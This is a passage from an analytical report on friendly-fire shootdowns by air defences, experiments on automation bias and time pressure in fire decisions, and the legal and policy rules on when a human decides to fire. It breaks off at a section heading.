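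The flight lasted less than five minutes, so the crew had no more time than that. Watching the track for more of that time would not have corrected its direction, because repeated measurements reduce random errors but not constant ones. If each bearing had a random error of 1 degree as well as the constant error of 107 degrees, averaging 100 bearings would cut the random error to 0.1 degrees and leave the constant error unchanged. Watching longer might still have shown the crew that the aircraft was climbing steadily like an airliner, but they would have had to weigh that against a course that seemed threatening.

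The crew needed information from somewhere else. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of a Canadian report on the disaster, notes that by Iran's own account its military coordination centre had access to civilian radar data and flight information for flight 752. A second attempt to get through might have saved the aircraft, but simply waiting for a reply probably would not have, unless the crew had been willing to treat silence as a refusal of permission to fire.

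Iran's rule in effect required that. The operator should not have fired without approval, just as a Patriot in semi-automatic mode does not fire if its crew does nothing. But Iran's safeguard was only a procedure, which the operator could break on his own. A physical lock controlled by headquarters would have stopped him, but it would also have prevented a battery from firing if it lost communications during a real attack.

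Iran's final report, as Canada's Forensic Team describes it, mostly blames the operator's actions. The team's own report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, disputes how much of the blame belongs to the operator. It argues that a 105-degree misalignment should have been obvious to the level of command directly above the battery, and that the battery and its commanders had very likely been in contact several times that morning to identify earlier departures from the airport.

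The Canadian team inferred those earlier contacts from Iran's stated procedures and had no recording of them. If the team is right, each earlier airliner was a chance to find the fault, because it would have appeared on the battery's screen in a place where the civilian radar showed nothing. Comparing the two displays would have been reversible, and the crew could have done it without a deadline. When flight 752 appeared, the crew had only minutes to discover a fault that had been there since the battery moved.

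### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg targeted three friendly jets in one night and fired at two of them. It was commanding air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier late on 21 December 2024 GMT (early on the 22nd local time).

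Marine Corps Times summarises the 152-page investigation that the Navy released a year later. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, the ship fired one missile at each of two Super Hornets that its crew had mistaken for cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it, and both survived. The second missile missed. The ship's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

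In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a longer account of the findings from a defence news site, and Marine Corps Times describe how one check after another failed:

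- The ship's IFF equipment had intermittent faults, and the people on watch did not know that it wasn't working.
- Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their identity and position, had gone down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
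- A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.
- Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew had labelled the two jets "unknown".

When an IFF system fails, the crew receives no reply, just as it would from an enemy missile. If the crew had known about the fault, they would have had a reason to give the missing reply little weight. According to TWZ, the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. As with the Iranian radar, the fault would have been exposed if somebody had passed on what they already knew, but not by watching longer.

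Some people may have identified the jets correctly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same general type, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one operator had received a correct IFF reply from the aircraft before the radar reduction. He wrote that another had recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. He also wrote that someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough. Eyer was writing about ten months before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. His account fits the investigators' conclusion, quoted by TWZ, that the information available to the captain, taken as a whole, did not justify firing.

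The best evidence about waiting comes from the second jet. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on a track the group had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". But the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Delaying the second shot by a minute or so would have given these warnings a chance to take effect, though the group reacted so slowly that a minute might not have been enough.

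Waiting longer would also have been risky. Returning jets and attacking missiles both fly towards a carrier, so if the tracks had been Houthi missiles, each extra second would have brought them closer to a ship with thousands of people on board.

### The third jet and the second missile

The case of the third Super Hornet is direct evidence that a ship's crew that has only prepared to fire can still discover a mistake without harming anyone. The ship had selected the aircraft as a target but did not fire, so the aircrew did not have to decide whether to eject and nobody had to stop a missile. The Gettysburg had already fired at the second jet, which made that mistake irreversible. The jet's crew considered ejecting but accelerated instead, and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

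This doesn't show that the crew deliberately delayed the third shot. Marine Corps Times and Task & Purpose both report that the ship tracked the aircraft without firing, but neither explains why. The crew may have recognised the jet, heard the radio calls or not finished the engagement. The case therefore supports the part of the proposal that keeps preparation separate from firing, but provides little evidence about how long to wait between them. If the track had been a real missile, the same restraint could have let it through.

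Marine Corps Times and TWZ describe no attempt to abort the second missile. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out, then saw it pass behind them and explode in the water. Motor burnout is a normal part of a missile's flight, and a missile that comes that close may simply have missed. The carrier gave no hold-fire order, but the cruiser's own crew could still have aborted the missile. On this evidence, the second jet's escape can't be counted as a successful in-flight abort.

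In a failed 2017 test of a different US naval interceptor, the SM-3, a sailor mistakenly marked the incoming target as friendly, which made the interceptor destroy itself, according to CSIS. Correcting a target's label can therefore stop an SM-3 shot without a separate order. But a wrong label can also abort the shot, as it did in the test, where the target got through.

### The American aircraft lost in 2026

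Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, during the first days of the war between the United States and Iran. *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, covers the incident in a single sentence. It doesn't say how the Kuwaiti crews identified the aircraft, how long they had to decide or whether they tried to check. The three losses may have resulted from one error or several. Until those facts are public, nobody can use the case as evidence for or against delaying the decision to fire.

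The most recent loss was a US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was recovered in good condition. Two days later, in its first public explanation, US Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters). An unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16.

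Central Command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces, and that a full investigation was under way. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, adds that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly. The public statements don't identify the aircraft that fired or its weapon, or give any timings. Even a full account will be only indirectly relevant to air-defence batteries, because a pilot has different sensors and a different latest firing time.

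Early official statements about such events deserve caution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public in 1988 that the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty later found that it was climbing, flying slower than that and inside the corridor. Anyone who had assessed the captain's delay from Crowe's account would have concluded that waiting had produced strong evidence of an attack.

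### Comparing the cases

The answers to the four questions differ a good deal, and for the losses of 2026 there are no answers yet:

| Case | Time available | What could have corrected the mistake | Could the crew have waited longer? | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 3 min 40 s from first suspicion to decision | The height on the ship's own consoles; the view from the Sides | Hardly | The captain did wait, by about 95 s, and the error survived |
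| Flight 752 | Less than 5 min | A reply from the coordination centre; an earlier alignment check | Unclear | Only if the crew had got through or had treated silence as a refusal |
| Gettysburg, two jets fired on | About a minute between the two shots | Knowledge of the IFF fault; radio calls from people who recognised the jets | Only at some risk to the carrier | Possibly for the second jet, if the crew had heard the calls |
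| Gettysburg, third jet | Unclear | Unclear | The crew never fired | Not firing avoided any harm, for reasons that remain unclear |
| Three F-15Es | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| F-16 | Under investigation | Under investigation | Under investigation | Under investigation |

In the three cases with enough detail to judge, somebody outside the firing crew had better information or could have obtained it: people on the Sides in 1988, at the coordination centre in 2020, and on the carrier in 2024. Delaying the decision to fire would have given that information more time to arrive, though it would not have repaired a failed radio link or made a distracted captain listen. With more time, the Tornado's changing flight path in 2003 might have corrected the Patriot computer's classification without anyone sending a message.

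### What accident investigations leave out

These cases can't show how often waiting works, because investigators study an engagement only after something has gone wrong. Suppose crews in each of two navies mistake 100 airliners for attackers and wait before firing. In the first navy, waiting exposes 90 of the mistakes in time, so investigators write ten reports. In the second, it exposes only ten, so they write 90. Every report from either navy describes a crew that waited and was still wrong, although waiting worked nine times as often in the first. To tell the two navies apart, someone would have to count the engagements in which nobody fired.

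Such engagements usually become public by accident. The Gettysburg's third jet is on record because the ship had just shot down another. The Maritime Executive reports that a German frigate fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea in February 2024 after the crew failed to identify it. Both missiles missed because of a technical error, and the mistake became known because the ship had fired. If the crew had waited, identified the drone and stood down, there would probably have been no news story.

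The Vincennes investigation contains a small part of the missing record. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft or other contacts 150 times, with 125 of the challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The investigators do not say how close any crew came to firing, what identified each aircraft or how late that information arrived. Those details would show whether waiting normally corrected mistakes in the Gulf and failed on 3 July for unusual reasons, or whether it rarely helped.

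One challenge to an airliner left a fuller record because Dubai's air traffic controllers complained. On 8 June 1988 the frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. The crew of a British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Challenging an aircraft is a reversible step for the ship, but an order to turn can endanger the people who obey it. A count that recorded only whether the ship fired would treat this incident as a harmless decision to hold fire.

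Investigators also study the opposite error, failing to fire on a real attacker, when it causes enough damage. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark, and the US military then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. A crew that holds fire on a real attacker and still stops it in time leaves no comparable lesson, although delaying the decision to fire is meant to produce that result.

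Recordings of uneventful engagements could fill part of this gap if someone kept and examined them. Analysts used the Vincennes's tapes to follow the airliner's height, speed and transponder code almost second by second. Similar tapes from the other challenges that month could have shown how often a suspicious track turned out to be harmless, and how many seconds before the latest firing time the decisive evidence appeared.

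## Experiments on people who must decide whether to fire

Experimenters can count the correct decisions to hold fire that accident investigators rarely hear about. They can also give some people more time than others, or give them deliberately wrong advice, and measure the effects. These measurements matter for the proposal because a delay prevents mistakes only if the person deciding uses it. But each experiment reproduces only part of the problem, and none had crews prepare a shot early and then decide late whether to fire.

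### More time to decide

People seem to catch more of a machine's errors when they have more time to decide. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants accept or reject a computer's suggestions for assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants detected more of the computer's errors with 25 seconds per decision than with 12. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure harmed their performance with or without a computer's advice, so part of the benefit of extra time probably came from seeing the X-ray better, not from checking the computer.

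Salatino and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a decision to fire. They had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In half the conditions, an AI made a recommendation first. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and some clearly ruled it out. Others were morally difficult because an attack would kill enemies but could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

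Participants attacked in 96% of the clear cases for attack, 2% of the clear cases against and 60% of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates. But participants felt less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4 seconds.

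Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as evidence that pressure makes people rely too much on AI. Their results don't show this, because they don't report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it. With so few participants, they could also have missed a modest effect on decisions. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), a related experiment with cadets, compared an aggressive AI with a cautious one. The AI's advice did influence decisions in the morally difficult cases, and participants again felt less responsible when they worked with either AI.

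These results support giving people more time, but they don't show how much is enough. None of the experiments tested a fixed minimum, such as the five seconds one proposal would require. The useful amount also depends on the task, since 12 seconds was the shorter condition in one experiment and longer than either condition in another.

### When the machine disagrees

Extra time helps little if the person has nothing left to examine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants could take as long as they liked to decide and still gave way to worthless advice. They saw eight images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, and each image had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at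 random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them which of their answers were right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was random. Less certain participants were easier to sway. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't. Participants were also more willing to change an answer from "enemy" to "civilian" than from "civilian" to "enemy", so the robot was somewhat more successful at persuading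 them not to fire than at persuading them to fire.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much less deference. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

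In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. The totals used for these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

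Even those figures understate the influence of wrong advice, because it can only reverse answers that were correct to begin with. In the untimed practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, which is little better than guessing. If their accuracy was the same in the easier rounds, wrong advice changed roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. Both rates are still well below the reversal rates in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the cadets and civilians could check the aircraft's features, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a symbol.

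Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. They put it at 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but these figures may be far too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four in nine of those rounds should have brought AI advice, which makes about 524. Kahn and colleagues count 516, close to that total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

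The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to the quality of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. This result is encouraging for crews that know how reliable their equipment is, but the crew of the Gettysburg didn't know that their IFF system was faulty.

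In an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and a more obscured view. After hearing from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. These results are from before most people had used an AI chatbot, so the pattern may have changed.

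Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system's classifications could therefore reduce its errors but also make the crew less likely to notice those that remain.

In the two aircraft experiments and in Holbrook and colleagues' work, participants committed to their own answer before they heard the machine's. An air-defence crew normally gets the machine's answer first, because the label is already on the screen when the crew first sees the track. The experiments therefore measure how easily a machine can change a person's mind, not how readily a person accepts a label before forming a view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive an AI's recommendation, or showing it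 only on request, because similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals.

After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against an assessment of a track. With a display like that, an officer on the Vincennes might have seen "climbing" listed as evidence against the F-14 label without having to look for it. A system that only recommends "hostile" gives the crew no such evidence to check.

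### Holding back a prepared response

A crew can recognise that it shouldn't fire and still fire, if firing has become habitual. Psychologists study this with go/no-go tasks, in which participants press a button for most items but must not press it for a few. When nearly every item requires a press, people often press for the exceptions too, although they know the rule. They make more of these mistakes when they respond faster. Participants in experiments with simulated firearms have made similar errors, shooting at figures they should have spared.

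These slips involve quick movements, often made in under a second. A crew that has most of a minute and must consent as a separate act should be less prone to them, though a crew that gets a sudden alarm with a launcher already at ready is closer to the laboratory task. The effect of frequency may carry over more easily. If nearly every track in training is a real missile, the crew gets almost no practice in refusing consent. Trainers could change this by including more tracks that look hostile but turn out to be harmless.

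### Authorising a shot and vetoing one

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures how much a person contributes to a joint decision with a machine. The machine labels each object as a target or not. The person either authorises each shot, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or can only veto it, as in automatic mode. In both cases, the person can also fire on an object the machine has labelled harmless.

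Let Y be the machine's label and X what the person decides. Then

person's share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

H(X) is 0 if the person always does the same thing and 1 if they fire half the time. H(X | Y) is the unpredictability that remains once the machine's label is known. The share of H(X) that remains is 0% if the person always follows the machine and 100% if their decisions have no connection with the label.

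Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to work out what a rational person would do. Hostile and harmless objects give overlapping readings, and an observer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. With equal weight on both errors and equal numbers of both kinds of object, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 would be right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87%. The person fires when the likelihood ratio from their own evidence exceeds

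threshold = (1 − P) / P × (V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)

P is the probability that the object is hostile, given the machine's label. The V terms are the values of the four outcomes: correctly holding fire (TN), firing on a non-hostile object (FP), stopping an attacker (TP) and letting an attacker through (FN). A label of "hostile" raises P and so lowers the threshold for firing.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used a factory inspection task in which 40% of the items were defective. A correct decision earned 1 point, rejecting a good item lost 1 and accepting a defective one lost 2. They calculated that a person with a sensitivity of 1, working with a machine at 2.3, had a 12% share of the responsibility. The person's share rose to 87% when the sensitivities were swapped. The table applies the same formulas to 1,000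 tracks, with hostile objects in place of defective items. The middle column adds a case in which both the person and the machine are good.

| | Person 1, machine 2.3 | Both 2.3 | Person 2.3, machine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's share | 12% | 47% | 87% |
| Times the person overrules the machine | 16 | 98 | 289 |
| Mistaken engagements, machine alone | 75 | 75 | 185 |
| Mistaken engagements, with the person | 73 | 41 | 67 |
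| Leaks, machine alone | 50 | 50 | 123 |
| Leaks, with the person | 49 | 27 | 45 |

The person in the first column prevents hardly any mistakes, despite being neither lazy nor biased. When the better-informed machine labels an object hostile, a rational person should hold fire only if their own evidence favours "harmless" by more than 7 to 1. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 gets evidence that strong for only about 7% of the harmless objects that the machine has mislabelled. More time with the same evidence would change little. If the extra time brings much better evidence, as in the middle column, mistaken engagements fall from 73 to 41, and leaks fall as well.

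Authorising and vetoing give identical results in this model because it leaves out time and the person in it always makes a decision. If the person instead fails to respond to one track in five, the case in the last column has 54 mistaken engagements and 116 leaks when the person has to authorise each shot, and 91 mistaken engagements and 60 leaks when the person has to veto. The gap grows as the time to respond gets shorter and people miss more chances to act.

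The model also assumes that the person and the machine have independent evidence. A Patriot crew that knows only what the computer displays may have almost none, so its share would be close to zero whichever mode it uses. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has real influence. They find that the person's share drops below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, if both value the outcomes alike.

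However, a high share is not necessarily good. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, because the toss is unrelated to the machine's label. The formula measures how much the person affects the outcome, so an assessment of an air-defence system would also need the two error counts.

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students, who judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group with help from a red or green light. They report that the model can predict how much responsibility people actually take on. The students had 30 seconds for each rectangle and a mistake lost them at most a point, so the test doesn't show whether the prediction holds for people under attack.

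### Experts and language models in a wargame

National-security experts deciding how much to leave to a machine may give its accuracy less weight than the model implies they should. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 experts play a wargame in 48 teams, then had three language models simulate teams playing the same game. The language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, have long been superseded, so the comparison is now of historical interest.

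The scenario put a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, with Chinese militia boats manoeuvring dangerously close. The ships had a new AI defence system that could pick out targets and fire by itself. The briefing said that it was 25 to 30% more effective when fully autonomous. Teams recommended orders to the president, and could select more than one of these:

- fire at nearby Chinese vessels
- hold fire unless fired upon
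- hold fire without the president's approval
- let the AI choose the targets and fire
- "AI decides target/human decides firing"
- let humans choose the targets and fire
- hold fire at all costs

GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the option in quotation marks more often than the human teams did, and 12 and 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 ordered fire on the Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

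Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85% of the time, and others read that it did so 95 to 99% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues found no evidence that this difference, or how well the ship's crew had trained with the system, affected the human teams' choices. They had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But a system that is wrong up to 30% of the time needs much more checking than one that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

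The game tested what people would recommend, not what they would do at a console. A team that chose to let AI pick the targets and humans fire never had to judge a track, so the result can't show whether leaving the firing decision to humans prevents mistakes. In the game's second stage, the president used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it fired on the militia boats and caused casualties.

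### Attention or momentum

Early preparation could affect the person who makes the final decision in two opposite ways. If the system has already tracked the object, calculated the intercept and readied the launcher, the crew could give its full attention to identifying the object. But each completed step could also make firing seem more like the natural conclusion, so that the person merely approves the system's recommendation.

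The time-pressure experiments favour the first prediction. If people detect fewer of a computer's errors when they have 12 seconds than when they have 25, a system that saves the crew 13 seconds of routine work should help them catch some of those errors. This assumes that the crew spends the extra time on the doubtful track. The captain of the Vincennes had an extra minute and a half but spent most of it dealing with gunboats instead.

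The best evidence for the second prediction is that Holbrook and colleagues' robot easily changed people's minds, and that cadets felt slightly less responsible when they worked with an AI. But in neither case had the machine prepared anything. It influenced people by giving an opinion, and would have had the same influence if the launcher had not been ready to fire. The go/no-go results are closer to literal momentum, though they concern habits built up over many trials rather than the readiness of a particular weapon.

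The two predictions can both be right, because "preparation" covers different things. Computing an intercept or readying a launcher saves work without suggesting what the object is, whereas labelling the track "hostile" does suggest what it is, and moving the track into a firing queue on the screen may do so too. On this evidence, designers have good reason to automate the first kind of preparation early, and to show the crew the evidence for a label at least as prominently as the label.

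An experiment could separate the effects. Every crew would get the same sensor data and latest firing time, but the system would prepare the shot early for half the crews and only after consent for the other half. The machine would mislabel some tracks, and evidence against the label would arrive partway through. Researchers would count mistaken engagements and threats that got through. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 8% and 18%, they would need about 175 mislabelled tracks in each group, a realistic number for a simulator, and more if each crew judged several of them.

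### From students to trained crews

The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be read as error rates for air-defence crews. Civilians gave way to wrong advice about twice as often as cadets in the same task, so the choice of participants alone can roughly double the percentage. The reason for the gap is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may have helped the cadets, but the cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft and took the test three years after the civilians. Cadets also differ from crews, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

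Real crews might do better or worse. They know their equipment and have more reason to be careful, but training has misled some of them, as when the Army taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military threat detection. Their participants also worked alone, whereas in several of the real shootdowns, people had the right information but failed to get it to the person deciding.

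The experiments are also short, and decisions come often. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey and had to identify an aircraft in every round. A battery's crew may watch thousands of harmless flights before anything looks like an attack, which tests attention differently. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises earlier work on robots and moral choices on related grounds. Most of that work used brief encounters and either-or dilemmas that allowed no intermediate choice. For an air-defence crew, the intermediate choice is often to wait and ask someone else.

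Comparisons between groups in an experiment are more likely to hold for trained crews than the exact percentages are, because both groups face the same artificial task. Trained crews will probably also miss more of a machine's errors when they have less time, and rely on it more when they can't check the evidence themselves, but these effects may be larger or smaller than in the experiments. No experiment with a trained crew has measured whether waiting reduces mistaken engagements enough to justify giving up a second shot.

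## Rules and proposals on when the fire decision should be made

Governments have had to write rules for firing without knowing how much a delay helps a trained crew. The law of war requires an attacker to check a target and to call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake, but neither it nor US policy sets a waiting time. Some writers want a person to decide in the last seconds before launch, while others want the important decisions made long before the fight. Some would let the machine fire at once against the fastest attacks.

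### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. Firing an interceptor at an enemy counts as an attack, because the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Whoever plans or decides on an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The attack must be "cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

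The duty to verify partly supports deciding late. In the earlier airfield example, a 20-second call to air traffic control fits easily into the two and a half minutes available, so a crew that fired without making it would need a good reason. Preparing early frees time for checks, so more of them become feasible. But the United Kingdom, for one, considers military as well as humanitarian factors when judging what is "feasible", so the crew could argue that waiting would have lost it the chance to fire a second shot.

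The duty to cancel is hard to apply to a missile that can't be recalled, and Article 57 doesn't require weapons to be recallable. After launch, the crew can no longer stop that missile, though it can hold back the next one, so it has to finish its checks before firing. If the missile can abort in flight, the duty continues until impact, and an officer who learns in time that the target is an airliner has to order the abort.

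Designers can sometimes choose whether a weapon stays under control after launch. The US military developed and tested LOCAAS, a small missile that could search an area for ballistic missile launchers and attack them by itself. Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that it never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought it too likely to hit the wrong target, especially on long searches. A data link would have let it request instructions, but would have added cost and given an enemy another target.

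Article 57 protects civilians, so it does not cover the earlier mistakes involving the British Tornado and the US Navy jets. For operations at sea or in the air it requires "all reasonable precautions", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its commentary on the treaty, describes as slightly less demanding. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the treaty. The ICRC regards the duty to cancel as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined, but words it as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel.

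### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a new edition on 25 January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new edition the first major update (Scharre 2023, in *Noteworthy*). The directive applies to the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

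It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Patriot fits that definition in automatic mode, even though its crew can stop it. The definition depends on whether a person has to act, not on when the system fires. A system that fires as soon as a track meets its criteria and one that holds every shot until the latest firing time are both autonomous if they fire without consent, although the second gives a crew far longer to object.

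The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets up a process in which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, writes that it doesn't require a person to approve each shot, or even to supervise. Officers have sometimes taken it to require more. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on US defences against drones, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

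One provision requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time frame that fits the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise to stop or request further input. This limits how long a weapon may keep acting by itself, but not how soon it may fire.

The directive also exempts many air defences from senior review. The exemption covers supervised autonomous systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle, provided that the systems fire at objects and not people. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

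On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, orders the department to update its autonomous-weapons policy and places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.) *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The department does not appear to have published a new edition by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still appears to be current.

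### Waiting once the shot is ready

In 2016, Paul Scharre argued for keeping the final decision with a person. In a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group on AI policy, he wrote that for many uses a weapon could keep a person in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". That person would "only remain in charge of authorizing targets for engagement" and would not have to steer the weapon. Scharre was writing about weapons in general, but if air defence divided the work the same way, the computer would track the object, calculate the intercept and ready the launcher, and the crew would decide whether to fire.

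This preserves the option value of waiting, and nothing fires without consent, as in semi-automatic mode. In *LERA*, Liu (2026) proposes the same default for all automated systems. Liu argues that most systems can act unless someone interrupts them, and that designers should reverse this, so that a system stays blocked, like an open circuit breaker, until it receives a judgement permitting it to act.

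Patriot's Weapon Safe control already works roughly this way. But Liu considers only whether a judgement must come before the act, not how good that judgement is. The crew that shot down the Tornado did make a judgement, so this kind of block would have let them fire.

The main objection to a late decision is that the crew must make it when thinking clearly is hardest. They may be tired, frightened or watching several tracks, and they have already given up the chance of a second shot. If a person at a distant headquarters must authorise each target and the enemy jams the radios, authorisation may not arrive in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest argument for autonomy, but notes that a mistake is also most dangerous when nobody can intervene. The problem is smaller for a battery with its own crew, because the person who consents can sit at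 the console.

### A guaranteed five seconds

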